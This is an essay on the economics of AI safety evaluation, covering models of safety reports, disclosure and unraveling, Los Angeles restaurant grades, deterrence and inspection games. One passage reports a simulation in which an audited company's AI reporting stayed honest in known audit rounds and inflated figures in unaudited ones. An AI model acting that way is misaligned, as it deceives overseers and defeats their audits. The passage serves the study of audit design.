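In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the share of users who understand certificates doesn't depend on whether understanding them is worth the effort. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) let users decide whether to make that effort. They write about news media, but the reports in their model could just as well come from an evaluator.

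A developer earns b_c whenever a user adopts its product, and pays an extra c_c to make the product safe. A user gains b_u from a safe product and loses c_u, which is larger than b_u, from an unsafe one. The user can pay a fee c_i to follow reports that have probability q of correctly identifying a product as safe or unsafe.

| Developer | User | User's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
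| Safe | Always adopts | b_u | b_c − c_c |
| Safe | Follows paid reports | q·b_u − c_i | q·b_c − c_c |
| Safe | Never adopts | 0 | −c_c |
| Unsafe | Always adopts | −c_u | b_c |
| Unsafe | Follows paid reports | −(1 − q)·c_u − c_i | (1 − q)·b_c |
| Unsafe | Never adopts | 0 | 0 |

Users can also follow free reports that are no better than a coin toss.

Most of these users give a developer no reason to be careful. Those who always adopt, never adopt or toss a coin treat safe and unsafe developers alike. Only users who follow accurate reports make a difference: they adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If they make up a share x of all users, safety earns the developer an extra x(2q − 1)b_c. Safety therefore pays if

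x > c_c / ((2q − 1)·b_c).

Suppose that adoption is worth 4 to the developer and safety costs 1. With perfect reports, a quarter of users must follow them for safety to be worth its cost. The required share rises to 31% at 90% accuracy and 42% at 80%. At 60% accuracy the formula gives 125%, so safety wouldn't be worth its cost even if every user followed the reports. With these values, the same is true of any reports less than 62.5% accurate.

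This condition is hard for evaluators to meet, because they often have little time and limited access. An evaluator that wrongly clears many unsafe models weakens the incentive for safety. Wrongly condemning safe models also weakens it, because developers then lose customers whether or not their models are safe.

### Why users stop paying

A report is useful to a user only while there are unsafe products to avoid. Let y be the share of products that are safe. Paying for reports beats adopting everything if

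q·c_u·(1 − y) > (1 − q)·b_u·y + c_i.

The left side is the harm that reports help the user avoid. The right side is the benefit lost when reports wrongly reject safe products, plus the fee.

In one simulation by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, while reports cost 0.05 and are right 90% of the time. Users do better without reports once about 88% of products are safe. If 90% are safe, a user who adopts every product gets 0.28 on average, and one who pays for reports gets 0.266. Users then stop paying for reports, and unsafe developers can make money again.

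Making the reports free (c_i = 0) wouldn't fully solve this. With the other values unchanged, users would stop following reports once about 95% of products were safe, because beyond that point they would lose more from false alarms than they would gain from avoiding the few unsafe products. Only free, perfectly accurate reports would remain worth following until every product was safe.

Users who adopt everything are free-riding on those who pay for safety reports, like the buyers in Varian's market who don't check prices. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the same problem in financial markets in 1980. Investors who research companies push share prices towards their true value. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could recover the cost of research, so investors would stop doing it and prices would become inaccurate. Some mispricing has to remain for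 research to be profitable, just as some unsafe AI products have to remain for users to keep paying for safety reports.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which users and developers gradually copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best choice. This often produces a cycle. Many users follow reports, so developers make safe products. Users then start adopting every product, unsafe developers spread, and reports become worth paying for again.

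The market can also collapse. If too few products are safe, even an accurate report isn't worth its fee, and users avoid AI altogether. With the values above, this happens when fewer than about 30% of products are safe. Safe developers then pay the cost of safety without attracting customers, so they disappear too. In one pair of simulations, the market kept cycling when 50% of developers were safe at the start but collapsed when 45% were. Under another set of values, 38.6% of the 1,172,286 starting mixes of users and developers tested led to collapse.

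The collapse may be less permanent than these figures suggest. In separate simulations with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried something at random, markets repeatedly recovered after reaching a state in which every product was unsafe and no user adopted any of them. A real market might recover for similar reasons, for example if a new developer tries to build its reputation on safety. But the simulations don't show how long that would take outside the model, or how much harm would occur first.

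### Reports that cost users nothing

An earlier model by many of the same researchers gives a more hopeful result. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), *Media and responsible AI governance*, commentators pay for their own investigations and users read the findings for free. When commentators always reported accurately on developers, users came to trust the reports and developers came to build safe products, without regulators needing to enforce anything.

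The reports are perfect, so the condition for safety is the one above with q = 1. In this paper's simulations, adoption adds 4 to a developer's payoff and safety subtracts 0.5, so developers do better by being safe once an eighth of users follow the reports.

The safe outcome is also stable in this model, whereas the other model cycles. The main reason is that Balabanova and colleagues give users only two choices: follow the commentators or never adopt AI. Users can't adopt every AI system and rely on other people's caution, so the free-riding that drives the cycles can't occur. Many real chatbot users probably do free-ride this way, so the cycling model is more realistic on this point.

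Commentators can also free-ride in Balabanova and colleagues' model, by guessing instead of investigating. If every user follows them, a commentator does better by investigating than by guessing only if the investigation costs less than p_w(b_I + c_w), where p_w is the chance that a guess is wrong, b_I the reputation gained from a correct report and c_w the reputation lost through a wrong one. If half of all guesses are wrong and both reputation terms equal 1, this threshold is 1. When commentators had little reputation at stake, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

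In one version of the model, commentators investigate regulators instead of developers. It builds on work by Alalawi and colleagues, who found that effective regulation and safe development required "discerning" users, who trust AI developers only if the regulator does its job. When commentators reported accurately on the regulator, users, developers and regulators all cooperated under a wide range of conditions. The exception was a market where regulation was very expensive and even unsafe AI gave users a small benefit, so they had less reason to reject it.

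Discerning users could in principle make an untested developer safer by insisting on good regulation, because a regulator can inspect developers that no evaluator has tested. This version is therefore more relevant to untested developers than one in which commentators report on each developer directly. But the pressure on developers comes from the regulator's power to punish, which independent evaluators don't have.

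### Competition without evaluators

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can get good AI systems by choosing among competing providers, without an outside evaluator, even if no single provider shares the user's aims.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system favours better treatments, but also its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company sponsors a system, these biases cancel out on average. The general assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' aims is within ε of the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever she does and whatever the facts turn out to be.

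In one version, the user evaluates all the providers and then picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues show that in any equilibrium she gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned provider would give her. If ε is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the doctor did much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system. Any provider could then win her over by offering one. In equilibrium no provider wants to do so, so each of them must like the current outcome at least as much as the one the aligned system would produce. The current outcome must then also score at least as well on the weighted average of their aims. But that average is almost the same as the doctor's own aims, so she can't be much worse off than she would be with the aligned system.

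Collina and colleagues tested the assumption about averages by having a language model rate moral scenarios and films under 100 differently worded instructions. The best weighted combination of these ratings had about 52% less error than the best single set for the moral scenarios, and over 70% less for the films. A simple average did worse than the best single set for the films, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. In simulated markets with up to six providers, users usually did better than the theoretical guarantee, and adding a second provider often brought a large improvement.

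The guarantee covers only how well the user herself is served, not the quality of the providers she doesn't choose. The model doesn't need evaluators because it assumes the user already knows everything an evaluator could tell her. She knows how each system will behave, works out how well it would serve her and uses it in the best possible way. The model also assumes that providers cannot change their systems after she has chosen and that all users have the same aims. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. A user who can't judge a product's reliability even after using it doesn't satisfy them.

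The assumption about averages is also harder to defend for safety than for drug recommendations. One company's bias towards its own drug offsets another's, but every developer saves money by doing less safety work. If all their aims are biased in this direction, so is any weighted average of them, which makes ε large and the guarantee weak.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

None of these models covers how well people use information about an AI system once they have it. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 330 participants recruited online.

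Participants completed three sets of ten short tasks. They judged whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether a loan application should succeed and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each task, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies.

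Economists call a bad product that looks like a good one a "lemon", after George Akerlof's 1970 article about used cars. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants were not told how many. The researchers also varied what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score. All good systems scored well, but so did a third of the lemons.
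- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed every lemon.

Each combination of lemons with no or partial disclosure had 50 participants. Another 30 had full disclosure in the market with nine lemons.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a good score is really good | Extra coins per ten tasks from seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
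| 3 | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Partial disclosure didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. Seeing the scores reduced the odds of picking a lemon by about 91% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. In the first two markets, this led to roughly one extra correct answer in ten tasks. With nine lemons, a system with a good score was right only about a third of the time, so participants would have done better answering on their own, but many still used the AI systems.

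Experience did little to make up for missing information. Participants learned after every task whether the answer was correct, yet their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved over 30 rounds. They overestimated the number when there were three lemons and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Users of many real AI products would learn even less, because nobody tells them whether an answer was right.

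Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten tasks, about the value of three correct answers, compared with no disclosure in the same market. But participants handed only 58% of the tasks to an AI system, even though they could identify one that was right 90% of the time, and gave up about a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but didn't test these explanations.

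This reluctance would also weaken the reward for safe developers. As a rough illustration, suppose that users in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues adopted a safe product only 58% of the time when a perfect report cleared it. If adoption is worth 4 to a developer and safety costs 1, the share of users who must follow reports would rise from 25% to 43%.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can use a simple score to avoid bad AI systems. It probably overstates how many would do so in practice, since the scores appeared right next to the choice and participants had to pass a comprehension check first. The simulated systems never improved or changed their price, so the experiment can't show whether informed users protect uninformed ones or whether untested developers respond.

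### What an untested developer would gain by improving

In the model by Zhang and colleagues, B can always get a certificate, but many real developers can't because evaluators have too little capacity or because there are legal obstacles.

In the example where half of users understand certificates and A has one, B may gain nothing from building a model as reliable as A's if no evaluator will examine it. Users can't see that B's model has become more reliable, but they notice that it has become slower, and B now pays the higher running cost. By the same formulas, B's profit falls from 0.376 to 0.222, even before it pays F. B would earn more by keeping its unreliable model and selling it cheaply.

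The same thing happens in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. If nobody has examined a developer, a report on its product can only be a guess, so q is 0.5. This makes 2q − 1 zero, and the developer doesn't benefit from being safe, even if every user follows accurate reports about its competitors.

These calculations leave out anything users might conclude from a missing certificate. Zhang and colleagues deliberately model users who respond to the certificates they understand and don't ask why a developer has none.

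## What buyers infer about a developer that has not been tested

Buyers may well wonder why a developer has no test results. If they assume it is hiding something, they will pay less for its model, which gives the developer a reason to get tested even though nobody is forcing it to. Economists call this unraveling, because the best sellers stop benefiting from silence first, then the next best, until only the worst have no results to show.

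### How silence gives a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to explain the idea. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows how many. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So he does best by stating the exact number, even if he is the only seller and will never see these buyers again.

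A seller can always state his exact quality and get the price that buyers pay for it, so anything else he chooses to say must earn him at least as much. But buyers who reason correctly don't overpay on average. If a vague statement earned one seller more than his quality is worth, it would earn another seller less, and that seller would state his exact quality instead. Each seller therefore gets the price he would get by revealing everything.

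Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result independently. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer notices when something is missing.

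An accurate test by an outsider can serve as a safety claim that buyers know is true. Suppose that the safety of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. With no tests, every model sells for 0.5. If a free test becomes available, developers with models above 0.5 take it and earn more. The remaining untested models average 0.25, so developers with models between 0.25 and 0.5 now want a test too. The average then falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only a developer with a model at 0 has nothing to gain from a test.

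Testing some developers has a spillover effect on the others. An untested developer's price falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because its competitors were tested, although its own model has not changed.

If a test costs c, the process stops early. Let t be the safety level at which a developer earns the same with or without a test. Untested models then average t/2, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

Long (2023) derives the same cut-off in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*, a preprint about certificates for used cars. If a test costs 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay untested and sell for 0.10. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody seeks a test. For an AI developer, the cost would include a fee, staff time and any delay to the launch.

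### When some developers cannot get a test

The inference is weaker if buyers know that some developers have no results because evaluators are short of staff or the law gets in the way. Suppose that 30% of developers can't get a test whatever their quality, and that buyers can't tell which ones they are. These developers average 0.5. The other 70% seek a test if they are above the cut-off t, so the equation becomes

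t − 0.1 = (0.15 + 0.35t²) / (0.3 + 0.7t).

The right-hand side is the average safety of all untested models. The 0.15 comes from the developers that can't get a test (0.3 × 0.5), and the 0.35t² comes from those that choose not to get one (0.7t × t/2). The solution is t ≈ 0.46.

| Developers that can't get a test | Cut-off if the test is free | Cut-off if it costs 0.1 | Price of an untested model if the test costs 0.1 |
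|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

When 30% of developers cannot get tested, every developer with a safety below 0.35 remains untested, even if the test is free. Buyers cannot tell these developers apart from those that wanted the test but could not get it. As a result, a developer with a safety of 0.9 that no evaluator has time to test gets 0.36 for its model.

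So far each developer's safety has been fixed, but if a developer can improve its model, the amount it would spend to do so depends heavily on how many developers can't get a test. Suppose an untested developer at 0.1 could raise its model to 0.5 and then get tested, which would leave it with 0.40 after paying for the test. If every developer can get a test, it now earns 0.10, so it would spend up to 0.30 on the improvement. If 30% can't, it already earns 0.36 without a test and would spend at most 0.04. A developer that can't get a test would spend nothing, because buyers would pay it 0.36 whether or not it improved.

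Grossman also considered products whose quality is too hard to describe or check, such as the workmanship of a car. The seller can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers are suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer that has not been tested could in principle offer similar compensation, but customers can only claim for failures they notice, and with a credence good they often don't notice them.

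The apple seller also knows what is in the box, whereas an AI developer may not know how its model would perform in a test, since much of the point of red-teaming is to find unexpected weaknesses. Suppose that no developer knows anything about its own model's safety and that evaluators publish every result. Buyers then have no reason to infer anything from the lack of a test result. Each developer expects an average price of 0.5 with or without a test, so none would pay 0.1 for one.

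### Buyers who misread silence

Unraveling also depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold information and a receiver then acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

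In the AI example, suppose that half of buyers draw the correct inference and the other half assume that an untested model is average, at 0.5. Every developer can get a test for 0.1. The cut-off then rises from 0.20 to 0.47, slightly higher than it would be if 30% of developers couldn't get a test. Even if the test were free, developers in the bottom third would stay silent. Feedback might eventually correct the mistake, but buyers of a credence good get little feedback.

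Other buyers may be suspicious enough but unable to understand a test report. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) found that sellers may not disclose voluntarily if too few customers can understand what they disclose. In the AI example, let k be the share of buyers who understand test results, and suppose the others pay the same for a model whether or not it comes with results. The cut-off becomes 2c/k. If a test costs 0.1, the cut-off is 0.4 when half of buyers understand results. When only a fifth do, it is 1, so no developer seeks a test.

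In Fishman and Hagerty's model, when sellers stay silent for this reason, requiring disclosure benefits the customers who understand it and harms the seller. It makes no difference to the other customers, so the customers who understand a report don't protect them.

### Competition and pass marks

Oliver Board showed in 2009 that competition can stop unraveling even if testing is free and buyers reason well. The weaker of two developers may prefer buyers to think it is much weaker, because the two then appeal to different customers and don't have to compete on price. In a standard pricing model where every customer buys from one of the two but some care more about quality than others, the weaker developer's price is proportional to the difference in quality that customers perceive.

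Suppose a rival's tested model is at 0.9 and an untested model is really at 0.7, so a test would reveal a gap of 0.2. If buyers assume the untested model is at 0.5, they see a gap of 0.4. The untested model's developer can then charge twice as much without losing market share, so it has no wish to correct the buyers.

A developer with a very safe model can also have a reason not to disclose how safe it is. If information about quality makes customers more willing to switch, prices and profits can fall for every seller, including the best one. The economists Hotz and Xiao conclude that voluntary and mandatory disclosure may lead to different outcomes.

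How evaluators report results also matters. Suppose an evaluator reports only whether a model passed, and sets the bar at 0.3. Models that pass average 0.65 and all others average 0.15, so a pass is worth 0.5. If the evaluator lowers the bar to 0.1, the averages fall to 0.55 and 0.05, and a pass is still worth 0.5. The evaluator can therefore charge almost 0.5 wherever it sets the bar, so it earns most when the bar is low enough for nearly every model to pass. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier without competitors may do best by revealing only that a product meets a minimum standard.

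Long gets a similar result from certificates that are sometimes random. A certifier that always reports exact quality earns the most by charging 0.25, and half of sellers buy. If about 23% of its results are random, it can charge 0.21 and sell to all but the very worst sellers, which raises its income by almost two thirds. As the share of random results rises further, its income approaches four times the original, though it can't sell a completely random certificate.

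In these cases buyers do suspect developers without a certificate, which is why the certificate is valuable. But a developer just above a low bar has no reason to make its model any safer, since buyers can't tell from a pass whether the model's safety is 0.11 or 0.9.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county decided to give restaurants hygiene cards. From 16 January 1998, every restaurant received a card at its next inspection. The card showed an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, and others let the owner choose. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in cities that required it.

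In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used this difference to compare voluntary with mandatory disclosure. They used inspection and sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 to measure how each restaurant changed once it had a card.

| | Display required | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene score | Up 4.40 points | Up 3.25 points |
| Revenue with an A | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |
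| Revenue with a B | Up 0.7% | Not significantly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | Down 1% | Not significantly different from an A |

Before the grade cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant that had to display its card.

Voluntary display produced about three quarters of the improvement in scores, as one might expect if diners were suspicious of restaurants that showed no grade card. But Jin and Leslie don't regard this as strong evidence for or against unraveling, since owners may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. The revenue figures are weaker evidence for unraveling. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or a C did not do clearly worse than those with an A, although the estimates are imprecise. Press coverage had stressed the duty to display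 cards without explaining that many cities didn't impose it, so diners may not have known what a missing card meant.

Jin and Leslie also found that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, which suggested that scores had not risen simply because inspectors had become more lenient. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed this finding in 2019. They argued that a large salmonella outbreak in southern California before the cards arrived had distorted the comparison, and they found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. If they are right, there is less reason to believe that kitchens became as much cleaner as the scores suggest.

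A more basic limitation in applying the study to untested AI developers is that the county inspected every restaurant. Owners who left their windows empty had been inspected but hadn't disclosed the result. The study therefore can't show how diners would treat an uninspected restaurant, or whether its owner would clean the kitchen.

Leslie was cautious about applying the findings to other markets. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a grade would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price. He added that insurers might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria. Like insurance customers, AI buyers have differing priorities.

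Disclosure on food labels is closer to partial unraveling. In the studies that Erlei and colleagues review, makers of healthier products disclosed nutritional information voluntarily, and makers of less healthy ones often didn't. Mandatory labels then shifted demand. Erlei and colleagues point out that most evidence on disclosure comes from products that are comparatively simple to regulate and whose quality buyers can judge after use.

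### When one developer's failure affects the others

In unraveling, a good result for one developer makes buyers suspicious of those without results. A bad result can do the same if buyers take it as evidence about the whole industry. In Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation, buyers know little about each member of a group, so they judge members partly by the group's past behavior. A bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it because distrusted newcomers gain little by behaving well, so they behave badly and confirm the distrust.

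When developers share a reputation, each has an incentive to free-ride on the others' safety work. Suppose there are five developers of equal size whose models buyers can't tell apart on safety. One of them could make a safety improvement for $3 million that would bring in $10 million if buyers gave that developer the credit. But buyers would notice only that AI had become a little safer on average, so the developer would get $2 million and its four competitors would get the other $8 million. It would lose money, so it doesn't make the improvement. If there were only two developers, it would get $5 million and go ahead.

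Restaurant chains have this problem too. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gives a restaurant a reason to keep its kitchen clean, but that franchised restaurants tend to free-ride on the chain's reputation. The strength of the incentive also varied with the number of repeat customers in an area. Hygiene grade cards still brought a significant improvement, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

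Distrust of the whole industry can make a developer improve its model if it can show buyers the improvement. In the example where 30% of developers can't get a test, an untested model sells for 0.36. Suppose a scandal at one developer halves this to 0.18, while buyers still believe test results. A developer at 0.4 used to stay untested because a test would have left it with only 0.30, but now it gets tested. The developer at 0.1 that could raise its model to 0.5 would have spent at most 0.04 to do so before the scandal, and will now spend up to 0.22. A developer that evaluators can't or won't examine loses half of its revenue and still can't show buyers an improvement.

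Buyers may instead blame only the developer that failed. Suppose it has 600 customers and an untested rival has 300. A bad test result drives away half of the 600, and 200 of them move to the rival. Even if a tenth of the rival's original customers also lose confidence and leave, the rival gains 170 customers overall. It has done nothing to earn them and may be no safer than the developer they left.

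Whether distrust spreads to untested developers or sends customers to them probably depends on what buyers think went wrong. If buyers blame a training method that every developer uses, distrust should spread. If they think one company skipped a routine check, its competitors should benefit. But the number of customers an untested developer gains or loses is a poor guide to whether it will improve. A developer that loses 70 customers because of another company's scandal has no more reason to improve than one that gains 170, unless becoming safer would win customers.

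### What a missing test can tell AI buyers

Milgrom's condition requires buyers to notice when someone withholds a result, but buyers of AI models often can't. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, so a system card that mentions no outside test could mean that nobody tested the model or that the developer withheld the result.

Buyers also can't easily tell whether an untested developer refused a test or couldn't get one. Evaluators could help by publicly naming the developers that declined and those still waiting. In the example, buyers would then pay 0.50 for a model whose developer can't get a test and 0.10 for one whose developer declined, instead of 0.36 for both. The developer at 0.1 would again be willing to spend 0.30 on improving its model and getting it tested. For open-weight models, buyers can infer less about the developer from a missing result,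 because anyone who downloads the model can test it without permission.

Ordinary users may not be sceptical enough to treat a developer's silence as a bad sign. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues doesn't show how users interpret silence, because the researchers decided what information to reveal and participants had no reason to think that a seller was hiding something.

Businesses and governments are better placed to notice missing tests because they can ask for the results. A bank that requests an outside test report and doesn't get one can demand an explanation. A government may also know which developers have refused its own testers. The White House pressed Meta to submit its models, for example, but that doesn't show whether any agency bought less from Meta because it hadn't submitted them. Purchasing records would be better evidence if they showed untested models losing contracts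 to tested models of similar ability and price, or selling for less than tested models of similar ability.

A large buyer can also refuse untested models without inferring anything about their safety. If buyers who make up 40% of sales did this in the example where 30% of developers can't get a test, the cut-off would fall from 0.46 to 0.31, and more developers would seek a test. Developers that can't get one would lose 40% of their sales, however safe their models were.

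## The chance of being tested next

A developer may make its model safer before anyone has tested it, because someone might test it later. Economists call this deterrence. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. For an AI developer, the gain is the money it saves by skimping on safety, and the punishment is whatever it loses when an evaluator publishes a bad result.

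### When a possible test is enough

The developer in the informed-minority example charges 10 and spends 6 per customer on a safe model or 4 on an unsafe one. It now has to choose between them before it knows whether an evaluator will test its model. The test probability, τ, is the chance that an evaluator tests the model and publishes the result. Assume that tests are accurate and that customers infer nothing from a missing result.

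The informed share of customers, α, leaves an unsafe developer only if there is a published test. On average the developer therefore keeps a fraction 1 − ατ of its customers, and safety pays if

p − c_H ≥ (1 − ατ)(p − c_L),

which rearranges to

ατ ≥ (c_H − c_L) / (p − c_L).

The right side is still 1/3. If τ is 0.2, the left side can't exceed 0.2, so a safe model earns less than an unsafe one even if every customer is informed. An unsafe model would then earn 6 per customer four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 4.8, compared with 4 for a safe model. If only half of customers are informed, τ has to be at least two thirds for a safe model to earn as much as an unsafe one.

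A bad result can also do damage that outlasts the current sale, for instance by costing the developer future contracts. Let L be this lasting loss, divided by the number of customers the developer has now. Safety then pays if

τ[α(p − c_L) + L] ≥ c_H − c_L.

With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, this becomes 0.2 × (3 + L) ≥ 2, so L must be at least 7. For a developer with 900 customers, that comes to 6,300 in total, which is 1.75 times what it earns from a safe model in one period.

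| Chance of a published test (τ) | Smallest lasting loss per customer that makes safety pay (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 37 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 0 |

A developer can lose only a limited amount. At an interest rate of 10% per period, a profit of 4 per customer in every future period is worth 40 today. A developer that would lose all of this after a bad result is deterred if τ is about 5% or more. A start-up that expects to last only one more period has at most 4 to lose, so τ would have to be about 29% to deter it.

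In this formula, doubling τ deters more than doubling L, because a higher chance of being tested also makes informed customers more likely to leave. Real offenders may respond differently. According to the literature review in *Certainty of Punishment*, some studies find that people respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, while experiments find the opposite.

If a developer knows that nobody will test its model without its permission, its τ is zero. It has nothing to fear from testing, however large L is and however many customers read test reports. Testing its competitors affects it through this channel only if that changes what it expects to happen to itself.

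Suppose L is 7, so that a developer does better with a safe model once τ reaches 0.2. If news of a competitor's test raises a developer's estimate of τ from 0.1 to 0.25, the developer will switch to a safe model. But the news could also lower the estimate, because an evaluator with few staff that spends months on one developer has less time for the others. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) allows for both effects among regulators. Action against one plant can show other plants that the regulator is tough, or use up the resources it would need to pursue them.

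### Who decides whether a test takes place

Under voluntary access, a developer can test its own model first, then invite an evaluator if it expects a good result and refuse otherwise. Most models might then get an outside test while the unsafe ones face almost no chance of one. But a developer that agrees to testing before it builds the model, and can't withdraw later, has to decide how much to spend on safety knowing that the test will come.

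If developers can't refuse, an evaluator can choose among them at random. With 20 developers and four tests a year, each developer's chance of being tested, τ, is 0.2, which is just enough to deter them when L is 7. With two tests a year, τ is 0.1, which deters nobody. The evaluator would then do better to announce that it will choose both developers from a specific group of ten. Each of those ten faces a τ of 0.2 and makes its model safe, although the other ten face no risk of being tested.

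The draw has to stay secret until developers have made their decisions. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports on its AI system over 12 rounds while an auditor checks some of the reports. When the company knew which rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and inflated its figure by five percentage points in the others, so the auditor found nothing wrong. It could no longer do this when the auditor chose rounds at random and kept the choice private. The simulation assumes the company will cheat when it can, so the result doesn't show how often real companies do.

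Secrecy can be hard to arrange even for a government. Shimshack and Ward (2005) explain in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* that American water-pollution inspectors had to choose plants by neutral criteria, such as location and the time since the last visit, rather than purely at random. They also had to discuss the plan with each plant's managers beforehand.

If evaluators test public models without consent, even an uncooperative developer has a positive τ. But an evaluator with only a customer's access will miss some weaknesses, and τ should count only tests that would reveal the problem. If evaluators test 40% of public models and find a serious flaw in half of the unsafe ones they test, the effective τ is 0.2. For models that developers use only internally, τ is still zero. Open-weight models are the easiest to test without permission, but a developer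 that gives its model away may have few paying customers to lose.

### When evaluators respond to developers

Evaluators also decide how much testing is worthwhile based on how many unsafe models they expect to find. Economists call this kind of situation an inspection game.

Suppose that a test costs an evaluator 1 and that catching an unsafe model is worth 5 to it, with α = 0.5 and L = 7 as before. If every model is safe, testing is a waste of money, so the evaluator stops. Developers then start to skimp, which makes testing worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable:

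- The evaluator tests 20% of models, so developers earn the same from safe and unsafe ones.
- 20% of models are unsafe, so the expected value of a test (0.2 × 5) equals its cost.

If the penalty L rises from 7 to 17, the evaluator saves money because it needs to test only 10% of models to keep developers indifferent, but 20% of models are still unsafe. Halving the cost of a test, however, halves the share of unsafe models.

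Agarwal and colleagues derive the same pattern for training one AI model to solve problems while another audits its answers. The share of good answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, and the audit rate depends on the solver's. They add that the models won't necessarily settle at this equilibrium, so the actual rates could keep changing.

An evaluator can do much better if it commits to a testing rate in advance. If it promises to test slightly more than 20% of models and developers believe it, every developer chooses safety. The evaluator does about as much testing as before, but the share of unsafe models falls from 20% to zero.

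*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies commitments of this kind by bodies such as welfare agencies, which announce how likely they are to check each type of claim. In their model, higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the agency worse off, even if claimants respond in the way that is worst for it. Keeping such a promise is difficult for an evaluator because it has to go on paying for tests that find nothing.

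### Paying evaluators to keep looking

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying for AI oversight. In its model, the government makes every AI company work with a private regulator, which can spend 1 unit on good detection methods or save the money and detect nothing. In the main example, good methods catch 60% of unsafe companies. Companies see the regulator's choice, then decide whether to work safely or skip precautions and finish sooner. The regulator slows down any unsafe company it catches.

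The government can pay the regulator a bounty each time it catches an unsafe company. Or it can make what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant payment, which the regulator receives unless it has missed an unsafe company. The table shows the regulator's profit when either payment is 1.2 per company.

| How companies behave | Payment | Profit with good detection | Profit with no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
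| Safe only if detection is good | Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Safe only if detection is good | Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Always safe | Vigilant | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty fails because good detection deters companies from working unsafely, which leaves the regulator with nobody to catch. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, regulators gave up on good detection and companies behaved as if there were no regulators.

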